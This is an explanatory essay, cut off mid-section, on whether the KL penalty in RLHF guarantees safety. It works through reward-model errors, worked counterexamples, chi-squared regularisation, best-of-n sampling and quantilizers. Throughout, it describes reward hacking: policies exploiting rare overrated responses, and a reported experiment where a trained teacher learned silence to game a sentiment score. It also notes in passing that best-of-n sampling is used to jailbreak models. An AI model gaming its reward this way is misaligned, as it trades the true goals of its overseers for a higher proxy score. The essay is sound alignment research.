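# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback safe without extra assumptions?

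## What RLHF optimises and what a safety guarantee would say

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preferences to train a language model. People compare the model's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to specify. For example, most readers can pick the better of two summaries even though few could write a formula for a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three methods that developers now combine after pretraining. These are preference training, which is mostly done with RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

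The score is only an estimate of what the designers want. Researchers distinguish the true reward, which the designers want to maximise, from the learned reward (or proxy), which training maximises. Optimising the learned reward hard enough may lead to responses where the estimate is wrong, so the standard method adds a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. To determine whether that penalty guarantees, without further assumptions, that the trained model will not behave badly, we need to define exactly what the penalised training optimises and what "badly" means.

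### From comparisons to a learned reward

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, written π(y | x). RLHF starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on good examples.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives a concrete case. Its reference policy had learned to summarise Reddit posts from summaries written by the posters. Hired labellers then chose the better of two candidate summaries of a post, and the researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons. The choices were noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

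Turning noisy choices into a score takes a statistical model of choice, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has some true reward r(x, y), and that a person who compares two responses prefers the first with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The reward model r̂ is a neural network, often a copy of the reference policy with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's parameters so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the response that the labeller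 chose and y_l the one that the labeller rejected.

This formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons can fix the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues show in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that this particular ambiguity is harmless, because rewards that differ only by such constants lead to the same optimal policy under the penalised objective.

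### The penalised objective and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning now looks for the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts x from the training distribution and responses y from π. The second term is the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

averaged over prompts. It is the mean, under the trained policy, of the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It equals zero when the policies coincide, and it is infinite when the trained policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy can never produce. The number β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence, so that a smaller β lets the policy move further. Implementations usually subtract β · log[π/π_ref]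 from the score of each sampled response and hand the result to a general-purpose algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Since r̂(y) = β · log exp(r̂(y)/β), the whole objective fits under one logarithm:

Σ π(y) r̂(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β))].

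The product π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and define

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this in turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. Under this policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(learned reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the same identity in compact form.

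Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and there are three possible responses. Response A answers correctly, B evades the question, and C is confident and wrong. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 4. With β = 1, the weights are 0.60 × e¹ = 1.63, 0.39 × e⁰ = 0.39 and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55, which sum to 2.57. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the probabilities in the third row below.

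| Policy | A | B | C | Mean learned reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 68% | 27% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 13% | 1% | 86% | 3.57 | 3.60 |

The exact optimum depends exponentially on the reward divided by β, so modest changes in β have large effects. Real settings of β can be far more extreme than those in the table. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scaled their learned reward to a variance of one under the reference policy, then used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles and β = 0.03 for Reddit posts. At β = 0.03, one extra standard deviation of score multiplies a response's weight in the exact optimum by e^(1/0.03), or about 3 × 10¹⁴.

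Training may not reach the optimum, π_β. In a test where they knew the reward function and could estimate the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the trained policy and the optimum after two million training episodes, though longer training largely closed it. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL at a target, 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another. A result about π_β therefore describes what the objective rewards, but an actual run may stop before reaching π_β. Stopping early is a separate safeguard with its own conditions.

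Rafailov and colleagues solved the closed form for the reward, r̂(x, y) = β log[π_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), and substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The Z term cancels, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly on human choices with no separate reward model. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), as a standard alternative for open-weight models. DPO targets the same penalised optimum, so dropping the reward model does not by itself avoid a problem with that optimum.

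In the other variation, Zhang penalises divergence from the policy that generated the training data, a recent checkpoint, instead of from a fixed reference model, so the reference changes during training. Suppose each update started from the latest policy, used the same learned reward, and solved its penalised problem exactly over whole responses. Then n updates at penalty strength β would produce the same policy as one update at strength β/n. A guarantee that relies on closeness to one trusted starting model therefore does not apply here without a separate limit on the total distance from that model.

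### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The closed form has the shape of Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times a likelihood, rescaled, gives a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r̂/β) as the evidence from the reward function, and π_β as the posterior. Under this interpretation, reinforcement learning with the penalty approximates the posterior, because maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π_β), as derived above. In the example at β = 1, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 60, the evidence favours C by a factor of e³ ≈ 20, and the posterior odds are about 1 to 3.

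This reading explains why the penalty would be useful even with a flawless reward model, which talk of reward errors leaves out. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that nobody wants a language model with a single output. That the penalty preserves fluent and varied text is therefore no evidence that it also limits the effect of errors in the reward.

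The Bayesian form does not make the result any better supported, because a posterior is only as good as its likelihood, and the likelihood here comes from the learned reward. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given for most of their argument, but they note in their discussion of limitations that it is always a proxy and that language models can exploit its mistakes. Their framework does cleanly separate two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. The guarantee in question concerns the choice of target.

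### Why designers expected the penalty to contain reward errors

The designers of RLHF's KL penalty had reward errors in mind from the start. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the learned reward is valid. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it to deter collapse and to keep outputs from differing too much from those the reward model had seen in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses it "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", in which learned reward keeps rising while true reward falls. More recently, *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as a widely used way to prevent reward hacking, which here means that the policy ends training with less true reward than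 the reference policy had.

The reasoning behind these statements is sensible. Many of the compared responses come from the reference policy or from models near it, so the reward model should be most accurate on text of that kind. A policy that stays close to the reference will mostly produce text of that kind. Its scores should then be mostly right. But the argument needs a notion of "close" under which accuracy really does carry over from one policy to the other, and it takes for granted that KL divergence supplies one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe the penalty as something developers add "with the hope" of preventing the policy from overfitting to an inaccurate reward model. They propose another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

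χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]² = ½ (E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1).

The chi-squared divergence here includes a factor of ½ that many textbooks omit. KL averages the log of the probability ratio under the trained policy, and chi-squared averages the ratio itself. When the reference policy also generated the comparisons, that average ratio is the coverage coefficient, used later to measure how informative the data are about a policy. Huang and colleagues note that KL is at most twice the chi-squared divergence, but that chi-squared has no general upper bound in terms of KL.

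The gap between the KL divergence and the average ratio is widest for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. A policy that always produces a response with reference probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) and an average ratio of 1/p. When p is 0.001, these are 6.9 nats and 1,000. In the medicine example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the KL divergence by about 7, from 0.54 to 3.60, and the average ratio by about 14, from 5.3 to 74.

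### Three meanings of "safe"

Judging whether a policy is safe requires true rewards. Suppose the designers value the correct answer at 1, the evasion at 0 and the confident error at −1, so the reward model is right about A and B but overrates C by 5. Let J(π) be the mean true reward of a policy π. The reference policy has J = 0.59. The optimal policy has J = 0.63 at β = 2, 0.42 at β = 1 and −0.73 at β = 0.5, while the learned reward rises throughout.

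One meaning of "safe" is low regret against the best policy. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than a comparison policy, here J(π_best) − J(π), and a guarantee would bound it by some small ε. The best policy in the example always answers A and earns 1, so the regret at β = 2 is 0.37. This standard is ambitious because a policy can meet it only if training succeeds, so a harmless policy that has learned little will fail.

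A weaker standard is that training should not make things worse, meaning J(π) should be at least J(π_ref), perhaps minus a small ε. Reward hacking means failing this standard. The example meets it at β = 2 and fails it at β = 1. This may be the natural standard for a developer who already trusts the reference model, but it gives no assurance of safety when the reference model is itself bad.

Both standards concern averages. Someone worried about a particular harm may instead want the probability of a specific bad behaviour to stay below some threshold. Suppose the behaviour is C, the dangerous answer, and the threshold is 2%. The reference policy meets this standard. The optimum at β = 2 fails it because it produces C about five times as often as the reference policy, even though its mean true reward is higher. A policy that always evades easily meets the standard, but its mean true reward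 is zero, well below the reference policy's.

Some of these standards imply others. The best policy is at least as good as the reference, so regret below ε against the best policy means a loss of less than ε against the reference. And if the bad behaviour always falls short of the best available response by at least L in true reward, then regret below ε keeps the probability of that behaviour below ε/L. With L = 2, as in the example, a regret of 0.02 means the dangerous answer appears at most 1% of the time. This second implication depends on the true reward reflecting the full severity of the harm. If a catastrophe scores only slightly below the best response, a policy with tiny regret can produce catastrophes often.

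KL-regularised training is also poorly suited to ruling out a behaviour completely. The factor exp(r̂/β) is positive for every finite score, so the optimal policy gives some probability to everything that the reference policy can produce. For a dialogue system that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues mention another target, which gives texts with curses zero probability and keeps the reference distribution over the rest. This target meets the third standard if a detector can recognise every curse. Such a detector is nearly realistic for swearing, but one for bad medical advice would be much harder to build.

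### What a guarantee has to cover

One guarantee comes free, but it concerns the learned reward. The reference policy is always available to the optimiser at zero penalty, so the optimum's learned reward must exceed the reference's by at least β times its KL divergence. To pass from there to the true reward, write e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) for the reward model's error. Then, with every bracket an average over prompts and responses,

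J(π) − J(π_ref) = (gain in mean learned reward) − (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]).

Training lowers the true reward exactly when the mean error grows by more than the mean learned reward. At β = 1 in the example, the learned reward rises by 0.85 and the mean error by 1.01, so the true reward falls by 0.17. A proof that RLHF does no harm relative to the reference therefore has to bound the growth of the error. The penalty helps only to the extent that a small KL divergence keeps that growth small.

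The bound must also hold for every true reward that the stated assumptions allow, because the designers do not know the true reward. Suppose that none of the comparisons included response C. A true reward of 4 for C then fits the human choices exactly as well as a true reward of −1, but a policy that favours C is excellent in the first case and harmful in the second. A guarantee has to cover both cases or state an assumption that excludes one of them. A single counterexample that satisfies the assumptions, even a contrived one, is therefore enough to refute the guarantee. Because people's choices are random, the guarantee will normally also hold only with high probability over the comparisons collected.

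Reports of typical performance are a different kind of evidence. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. This shows that the method worked on average over Reddit posts, as judged by one group of labellers, but not what would happen under a different true reward. Ziegler and colleagues had run into this problem the year before, when labellers preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the labellers hadn't judged quality in the way intended. Averages over samples are also weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a harm never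 appears in a thousand responses, its true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at 95% confidence.

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem with the form that a guarantee needs, for a variant of DPO that uses chi-squared regularisation. It assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is bounded, that the class of policies under training contains the regularised optimum, and that the rewards implicit in those policies stay within a known range. Under these assumptions, the theorem bounds the regret against every comparison policy at once with high probability, and the bound is tighter for policies that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues stress that a developer can measure the range of the implicit rewards, and clipping can enforce it. But the value of the regularisation parameter β that gives their sharpest bound across all comparison policies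 depends on quantities that include the unknown true reward, and they write that it is unclear how to choose it from data.

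## How a rare reward error survives a KL penalty

A single counterexample refutes a guarantee that rests on the KL penalty alone. Suppose that every ordinary response to a prompt has a reward of 0, both true and learned, and that one bad response has a true reward of −1 but gets 20 from the reward model. The reference policy produces this bad response once in a million samples.

This reward model is excellent by the usual measure, with a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶ × 21², or about 0.00044, on responses from the reference policy. Random testing would probably miss the flaw too. The bad response would have about a 12% chance of appearing at least once in a dataset as large as Stiennon and colleagues' with two responses from this reference policy per comparison.

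### The point at which the bad response takes over

In the exact optimum at β = 1, the ordinary responses keep a total weight of almost exactly 1, and the bad response has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 485, so it receives 485/486 of the probability, which is 99.8%. This policy's KL divergence from the reference is 13.8 nats, so the penalty is 13.8, which is less than the gain of almost 20 in learned reward.

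In general, let p be the bad response's reference probability. Since the ordinary responses all score 0, the odds of the bad response against everything else are

[p/(1 − p)] · exp(r̂/β).

These odds pass one to one when r̂/β exceeds ln((1 − p)/p), which is about ln(1/p) for small p. For p = 10⁻⁶ that is 13.8, so a response with a learned reward of 20 gets most of the probability once β drops below 20/13.8, or about 1.45. The threshold also follows from the KL divergence, which is ln(1/p) for a policy that always gives this response. The penalty for switching to it completely therefore cannot exceed β ln(1/p), however bad the response is, and any larger error in the learned reward is worth exploiting.

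| β | Probability of the bad response | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) | Average probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 465 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 7.6 | −0.38 | 4.6 | 146,000 |
| 1.25 | 90% | 18.0 | −0.90 | 12.1 | 808,000 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 20.0 | −1.00 | 13.8 | 996,000 |

Halving β is enough to take the policy from mostly harmless to almost entirely bad. The learned reward rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the failure. Even β = 2 is safe only by some standards. The mean true reward has barely changed, but the bad response is about 21,600 times as common as under the reference policy.

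Rarity offers less protection than one might expect, because the threshold depends on the bad response's probability only through its logarithm. If the bad response were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the threshold would fall from β = 1.45 to β = 0.97.

The example leaves out competition from good responses, which helps in practice. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are good, with a true and learned reward of 15. At β = 1 their combined weight is 0.01 × e¹⁵, or about 32,700, and the bad response's share falls from 99.8% to 1.5%. The bad response would then need a learned reward above 24.2 to get more than half the probability. But this protection disappears as β falls, because the policy eventually concentrates on the response with the highest learned reward, whatever the reference probabilities. At β = 0.5 the bad response's share rises back to 69%.

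### How small an average error would have to be

The reward model in the example was accurate on the reference policy's responses and inaccurate on the trained policy's. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product is at most the square root of the product of the mean squares, shows how far accuracy carries over. Write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the probability ratio, with e(y) again the reward model's error. An average under π is an average under π_ref with each response weighted by w, so

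E_π[|e|] = E_ref[w · |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²] · E_ref[e²]) = √(E_π[w] · E_ref[e²]).

The last step holds because E_ref[w²] and E_π[w] both equal the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over responses y. The mean error under the new policy is therefore at most the square root of the product of the coverage coefficient and the mean squared error on reference data. Huang and colleagues prove a version for differences in reward between two responses, which suits preference data because comparisons reveal only these differences.

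At β = 1 the coverage coefficient is about 996,000. Multiplying it by 0.00044 and taking the square root gives a bound of 20.96. The actual mean error is 0.998 × 21, which is also 20.96. The bound matches the error because the whole error is on the response whose probability grew, which is the worst case the inequality allows. No general bound that uses only the same two quantities can therefore be tighter.

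A low enough average error is sufficient if every response the reference policy can produce has probability at least p_min. The squared error on any single response is then at most E_ref[e²]/p_min, because a larger error would by itself push the average above E_ref[e²]. If the mean squared error is at most ε² · p_min, the learned reward is within ε of the true reward on every response. Any policy that scores at least as well as the reference under the learned reward then has a true reward at most 2ε lower than the reference, and this includes the penalised optimum at every β. With ε = 0.1 and p_min = 10⁻⁶, the mean squared error must be at most 10⁻⁸, about 44,000 times smaller than the already low error in the example.

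This condition is unattainable in practice for a language model. A 200-token response in which each token had a 50% chance of coming next has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response, so no test on sampled text could confirm that the error is small enough.

A bound on the learned reward also limits the trained policy's error. If r̂ always lies between 0 and R, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β), so the coverage coefficient cannot exceed exp(R/β). A mean squared error of ε² · exp(−R/β) is then enough to keep the trained policy's mean error below ε. This requirement doesn't depend on how rare the rarest response is, but it tightens exponentially as β falls. With R = 20 and ε = 0.1, the required mean squared error is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 2 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at β = 1. The bound doesn't give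 the number of comparisons a developer needs to reach a given error, which depends on what those comparisons cover.

### What a KL limit permits

Developers sometimes fix a KL target and adjust β to meet it, as Ziegler and colleagues did. We can then ask, without considering the reward model, how likely a bad event can become under a policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, if the reference policy produces that event with probability p.

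Let q be the event's probability under the new policy. Sort all responses into two classes, according to whether the event happens. Merging responses into classes can only discard differences between two distributions, so it can never increase their KL divergence. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The right-hand side equals q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln[1/(1 − p)] − h(q), where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Entropy of this kind is at most ln 2, and the middle term is never negative. Dropping the middle term, replacing h(q) with ln 2 and rearranging gives

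q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) uses the same two steps in a proof about bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a limit of 10 nats, one of the targets Ziegler and colleagues used, the formula gives 77%, and solving the inequality exactly gives 76%. A policy can reach the exact figure by raising the event's probability to that level and reducing the probability of everything else in proportion, so a one-in-a-million event can become the usual outcome. If the event started with probability 10⁻¹², the same limit would allow about 39%.

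Tightening the KL limit reduces the risk slowly. With a limit of one nat, the event's probability can still reach 9.5%. Guaranteeing that it stays below 0.1% requires a limit of 0.0059 nats, and training under that limit could hardly change any common behavior. Averaging the KL divergence over prompts weakens the protection further, because a mean of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred if the rest don't change.

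These figures qualify a claim made even in work critical of the KL penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in the introduction to *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. This is true when the KL divergence is small compared with ln(1/p), but false at the divergences the early RLHF experiments reached.

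The infinite KL penalty on responses that have zero probability under the reference model adds little protection, because language models normally compute next-token probabilities with a function that never returns zero. Every string of tokens therefore has some probability unless the developer blocks it by other means.

### Capping the probability ratio

Suppose the limit applied to each response's probability ratio instead of an average of its log, so that no response could become more than t times as likely as it was under the reference policy. An event with probability p under the reference policy would then have probability at most tp after training, and the mean of any nonnegative cost would be at most t times its mean under the reference policy. These bounds hold for any reward model.

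Best-of-n sampling imposes such a cap without any training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The bad response can win only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most np. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution for responses with distinct scores. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability

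F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

The two terms inside the powers differ by π_ref(y), and both are at most 1, so the result is at most n · π_ref(y). For n = 1,000, the bad response appears at most 0.1% of the time, even though it has the highest score.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers had treated this expression as exact, but it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n is. For n = 1,000 the bound is 5.9 nats. A KL limit of that size alone would allow another policy to give the bad response 48% of the time. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore differ by a factor of almost 500 in how often they produce the same rare harm.

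The coverage coefficient separates them better. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds several other divergences for best-of-n, including the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the log of the average probability ratio. This bound implies that the coverage coefficient is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about 500 for n = 1,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the mean reward error is then at most 0.47. In the example, the error is only 0.02 because the example is not the worst case for the inequality.

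Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n won comparisons against the reference policy at least as often as KL-regularised reinforcement learning did at the same divergence. But best-of-n requires n samples for every answer. The cap applies only to the sampling procedure, so a developer who trains a new model to imitate best-of-n outputs has to check separately that the new model stays within it. The cap is also useful only while n is small compared with 1/p. With n equal to one million, the bad response is selected 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers have used best-of-n as an effective way to jailbreak models, drawing out responses that safety training was supposed to prevent.

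Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the cap explicit. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by their score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never picked. The expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work.

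The essay *When to use quantilization* explains why the largest probability ratio between a policy and the base distribution is the right quantity to limit when the true costs are unknown. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as the base distribution does, an adversary can place all the hidden cost on that action, and the policy's expected cost becomes t times that of the base distribution. In the one-in-a-million example, this multiplier is 998,000 for the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1. The argument applies to every policy, so a low worst-case cost requires a low maximum ratio. Among policies that respect a given cap on the ratio, the quantilizer obtains the most learned reward, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

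A KL penalty with a bounded learned reward also implies a cap of exp(R/β), but it is less efficient than best-of-n at the same cap. With R = 20, a cap of 1,000 requires β = 2.9. If we include the competing good responses from before, which make up 1% of the reference policy and score 15, the KL-regularised optimum gives a good response 64% of the time. Best-of-1,000 does so 99.9% of the time and still gives the bad response at most 0.1% of the time.

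The bound on expected cost assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make an action worse. *When to use quantilization* points out that if the omitted part may be hugely positive as well as hugely negative, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guaranteed result. The base distribution might have an acceptable average only because rare benefits offset rare disasters, and a quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the disasters. The limit of tp on the probability of a specific event would still hold, but the bound on expected cost would not. MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. If a policy makes several capped choices in a row, the caps multiply, so a factor of 10 per choice becomes 1,000 after three choices.

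### Other measures of distance

Chi-squared regularisation lies between a KL penalty and a strict cap. In one form it maximises

E_π[r̂(y)] − β · E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

so the penalty is β times the coverage coefficient. Raising the probability of a response costs 2β · π(y)/π_ref(y) at the margin, and at the optimum this cost must match the response's learned reward up to a constant. The solution is

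π(y)/π_ref(y) = max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/(2β)},

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the one-in-a-million example at β = 1, λ is very close to −2. The ordinary responses keep a ratio of 1, and the bad response has a ratio of (20 + 2)/2 = 11. Its probability is 0.0011%, against 99.8% under the KL penalty with the same β.

The penalties differ because the ratio grows linearly with r̂/β under chi-squared and exponentially under KL. Huang and colleagues' method combines the two because the KL term keeps every probability above zero, which their training loss requires. The ratio in the combined method still grows only in proportion to 1 + R/β. The chi-squared penalty can also fail if β is too small, but in the example β would have to fall to about 0.00002 before the bad response received half the probability.

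Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to an error that equals 1 when the rare event happens and 0 otherwise gives q ≤ √(C · p), where C is the coverage coefficient. With C = 500 and p = 10⁻⁶, q is at most 2.2%. Making p a million times smaller would lower this ceiling by a factor of 1,000. Under a 10-nat KL limit, the same change only halved the ceiling.

Chi-squared regularisation cannot detect reward errors. If the rare response had deserved its score of 20, its probability would still have ended up at 0.0011%. The method moves little probability to responses that the reference data barely cover, which also makes it harder for a developer to discover rare, excellent behaviour.

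Total variation distance, a familiar alternative to KL divergence, gives much weaker protection. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. A limit of c on this distance lets the optimiser move probability c from some responses to others, no matter how rare those others were. The optimiser therefore does best by moving all of it to the response with the highest score. In the example, a limit of 0.01 raises the bad response from one in a million to 1%.

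Cohen and colleagues prove this for policies that act over many steps. Their Theorem 2 considers the policy that earns the most reward within a total-variation limit. If that policy gives an action more probability than the base policy does, then the action is optimal for the reward being maximised. Where maximal reward is dangerous, only dangerous behaviour becomes more common, even when the base policy perfectly copies one that the designers trust. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes an even larger mismatch between total variation and KL divergence. A policy can be within any small ε of the KL-regularised optimum in total variation and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, because it gives probability ε to a response that neither of them ever produces. The paper notes that theoretical analyses of RLHF often avoid this case by assuming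 bounded probability ratios, which amounts to assuming the cap discussed above.

### Whether such errors are contrived

The calculations for a single response with an absurdly high score also apply to any set of responses with similar scores and a combined reference probability of one in a million, such as all answers that pair a confident tone with a fabricated citation. The counterexample therefore requires only that the reward model badly overrate some one-in-a-million class of text. A neural network fitted to noisy comparisons is unlikely to avoid every such error.

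The error does not have to be large in absolute terms either. Huang and colleagues describe a case where all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and its other responses are worth 0. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0. With n comparisons there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears (about 14% for n = 1,000), and the reward model may then assign the score of 1 to the wrong one. For n = 1,000, its mean squared error is only 0.001. The worthless rare response has a learned reward 0.5 higher than the safe one and starts out 1,000 times rarer, so under the KL penalty it becomes more likely than the safe response once 0.5/β exceeds ln 1,000, or β falls below about 0.072. At β = 0.05 it has 96% of the probability, and the mean true reward has dropped from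 0.25 to 0.02. The chi-squared objective at the same β gives the safe response 99.7% of the probability.

The KL penalty would have worked in this example with a larger β. At β = 0.2, the safe response has 91% of the probability. But a developer would need to know how rare the misjudged response was to choose that value, and Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which, for every β, the policy either exploits the error or learns too little.

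The main reason to take rare errors seriously is that optimisation selects for them. Random testing finds errors in proportion to how often they occur, while the optimum weights each response by exp(r̂/β), and r̂ is the true reward plus the error. Among responses of equal true reward, it therefore favours the most overrated. The closed form makes this precise. Let s = 1/β, so that a larger s means harder optimisation. Differentiating the optimum's mean of any quantity f with respect to s gives the covariance of f with r̂ under that optimum. For the error this is

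dE[e]/ds = Var(e) + Cov(e, r).

Harder optimisation thus increases the mean error unless the covariance between error and true reward is negative enough to offset the variance of the errors. The mean true reward can still rise, because it changes at the rate Var(r) + Cov(e, r), which is positive when errors are unrelated to true reward. Ordinary noise in the scores may therefore slow improvement without reversing it. Harm requires a region where scores are high but true reward is low, as in the one-in-a-million example, and the optimiser will move towards such a region if the scores there are high enough.

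Real training may not produce a policy that favours the bad response. A policy learns from the responses it samples, so a run that never samples the bad response gives it no signal to favour that response. Two million samples from the reference policy would include a one-in-a-million response with a probability of about 86%, but a single appearance might change the policy very little. Any resulting safety depends on the search being weak, and a stronger optimiser or a longer run would remove it. A policy can also reach rare behaviour gradually, by first becoming slightly terser or more flattering, getting a slightly higher score, and continuing from there.

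Cohen and colleagues saw a policy find such behaviour within a strict KL budget. They trained a model to play a teacher in a chat, with the open-weight language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. Silent turns are short, so the conversation had room for many of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. In both settings it used most of the budget in the first few turns, because further silence is easy to predict once a conversation has gone silent. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time, and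 to that of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time.

This was one artificial task, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had not learned to earn much reward. The sentiment score was also a much cruder stand-in for good teaching than a reward model trained on human preferences would be. But the researchers did not plant the flaw that the policy exploited. They also used a hard budget because they could not find a constant penalty, the kind RLHF normally uses, that worked. When the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

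## Guarantees that depend on what the preference data cover

A guarantee for RLHF has to deal with responses that people never compared. Learning theorists do this through the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the data represent what a given policy does. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, it is the average probability ratio from before, which Huang and colleagues write as

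C(π) = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

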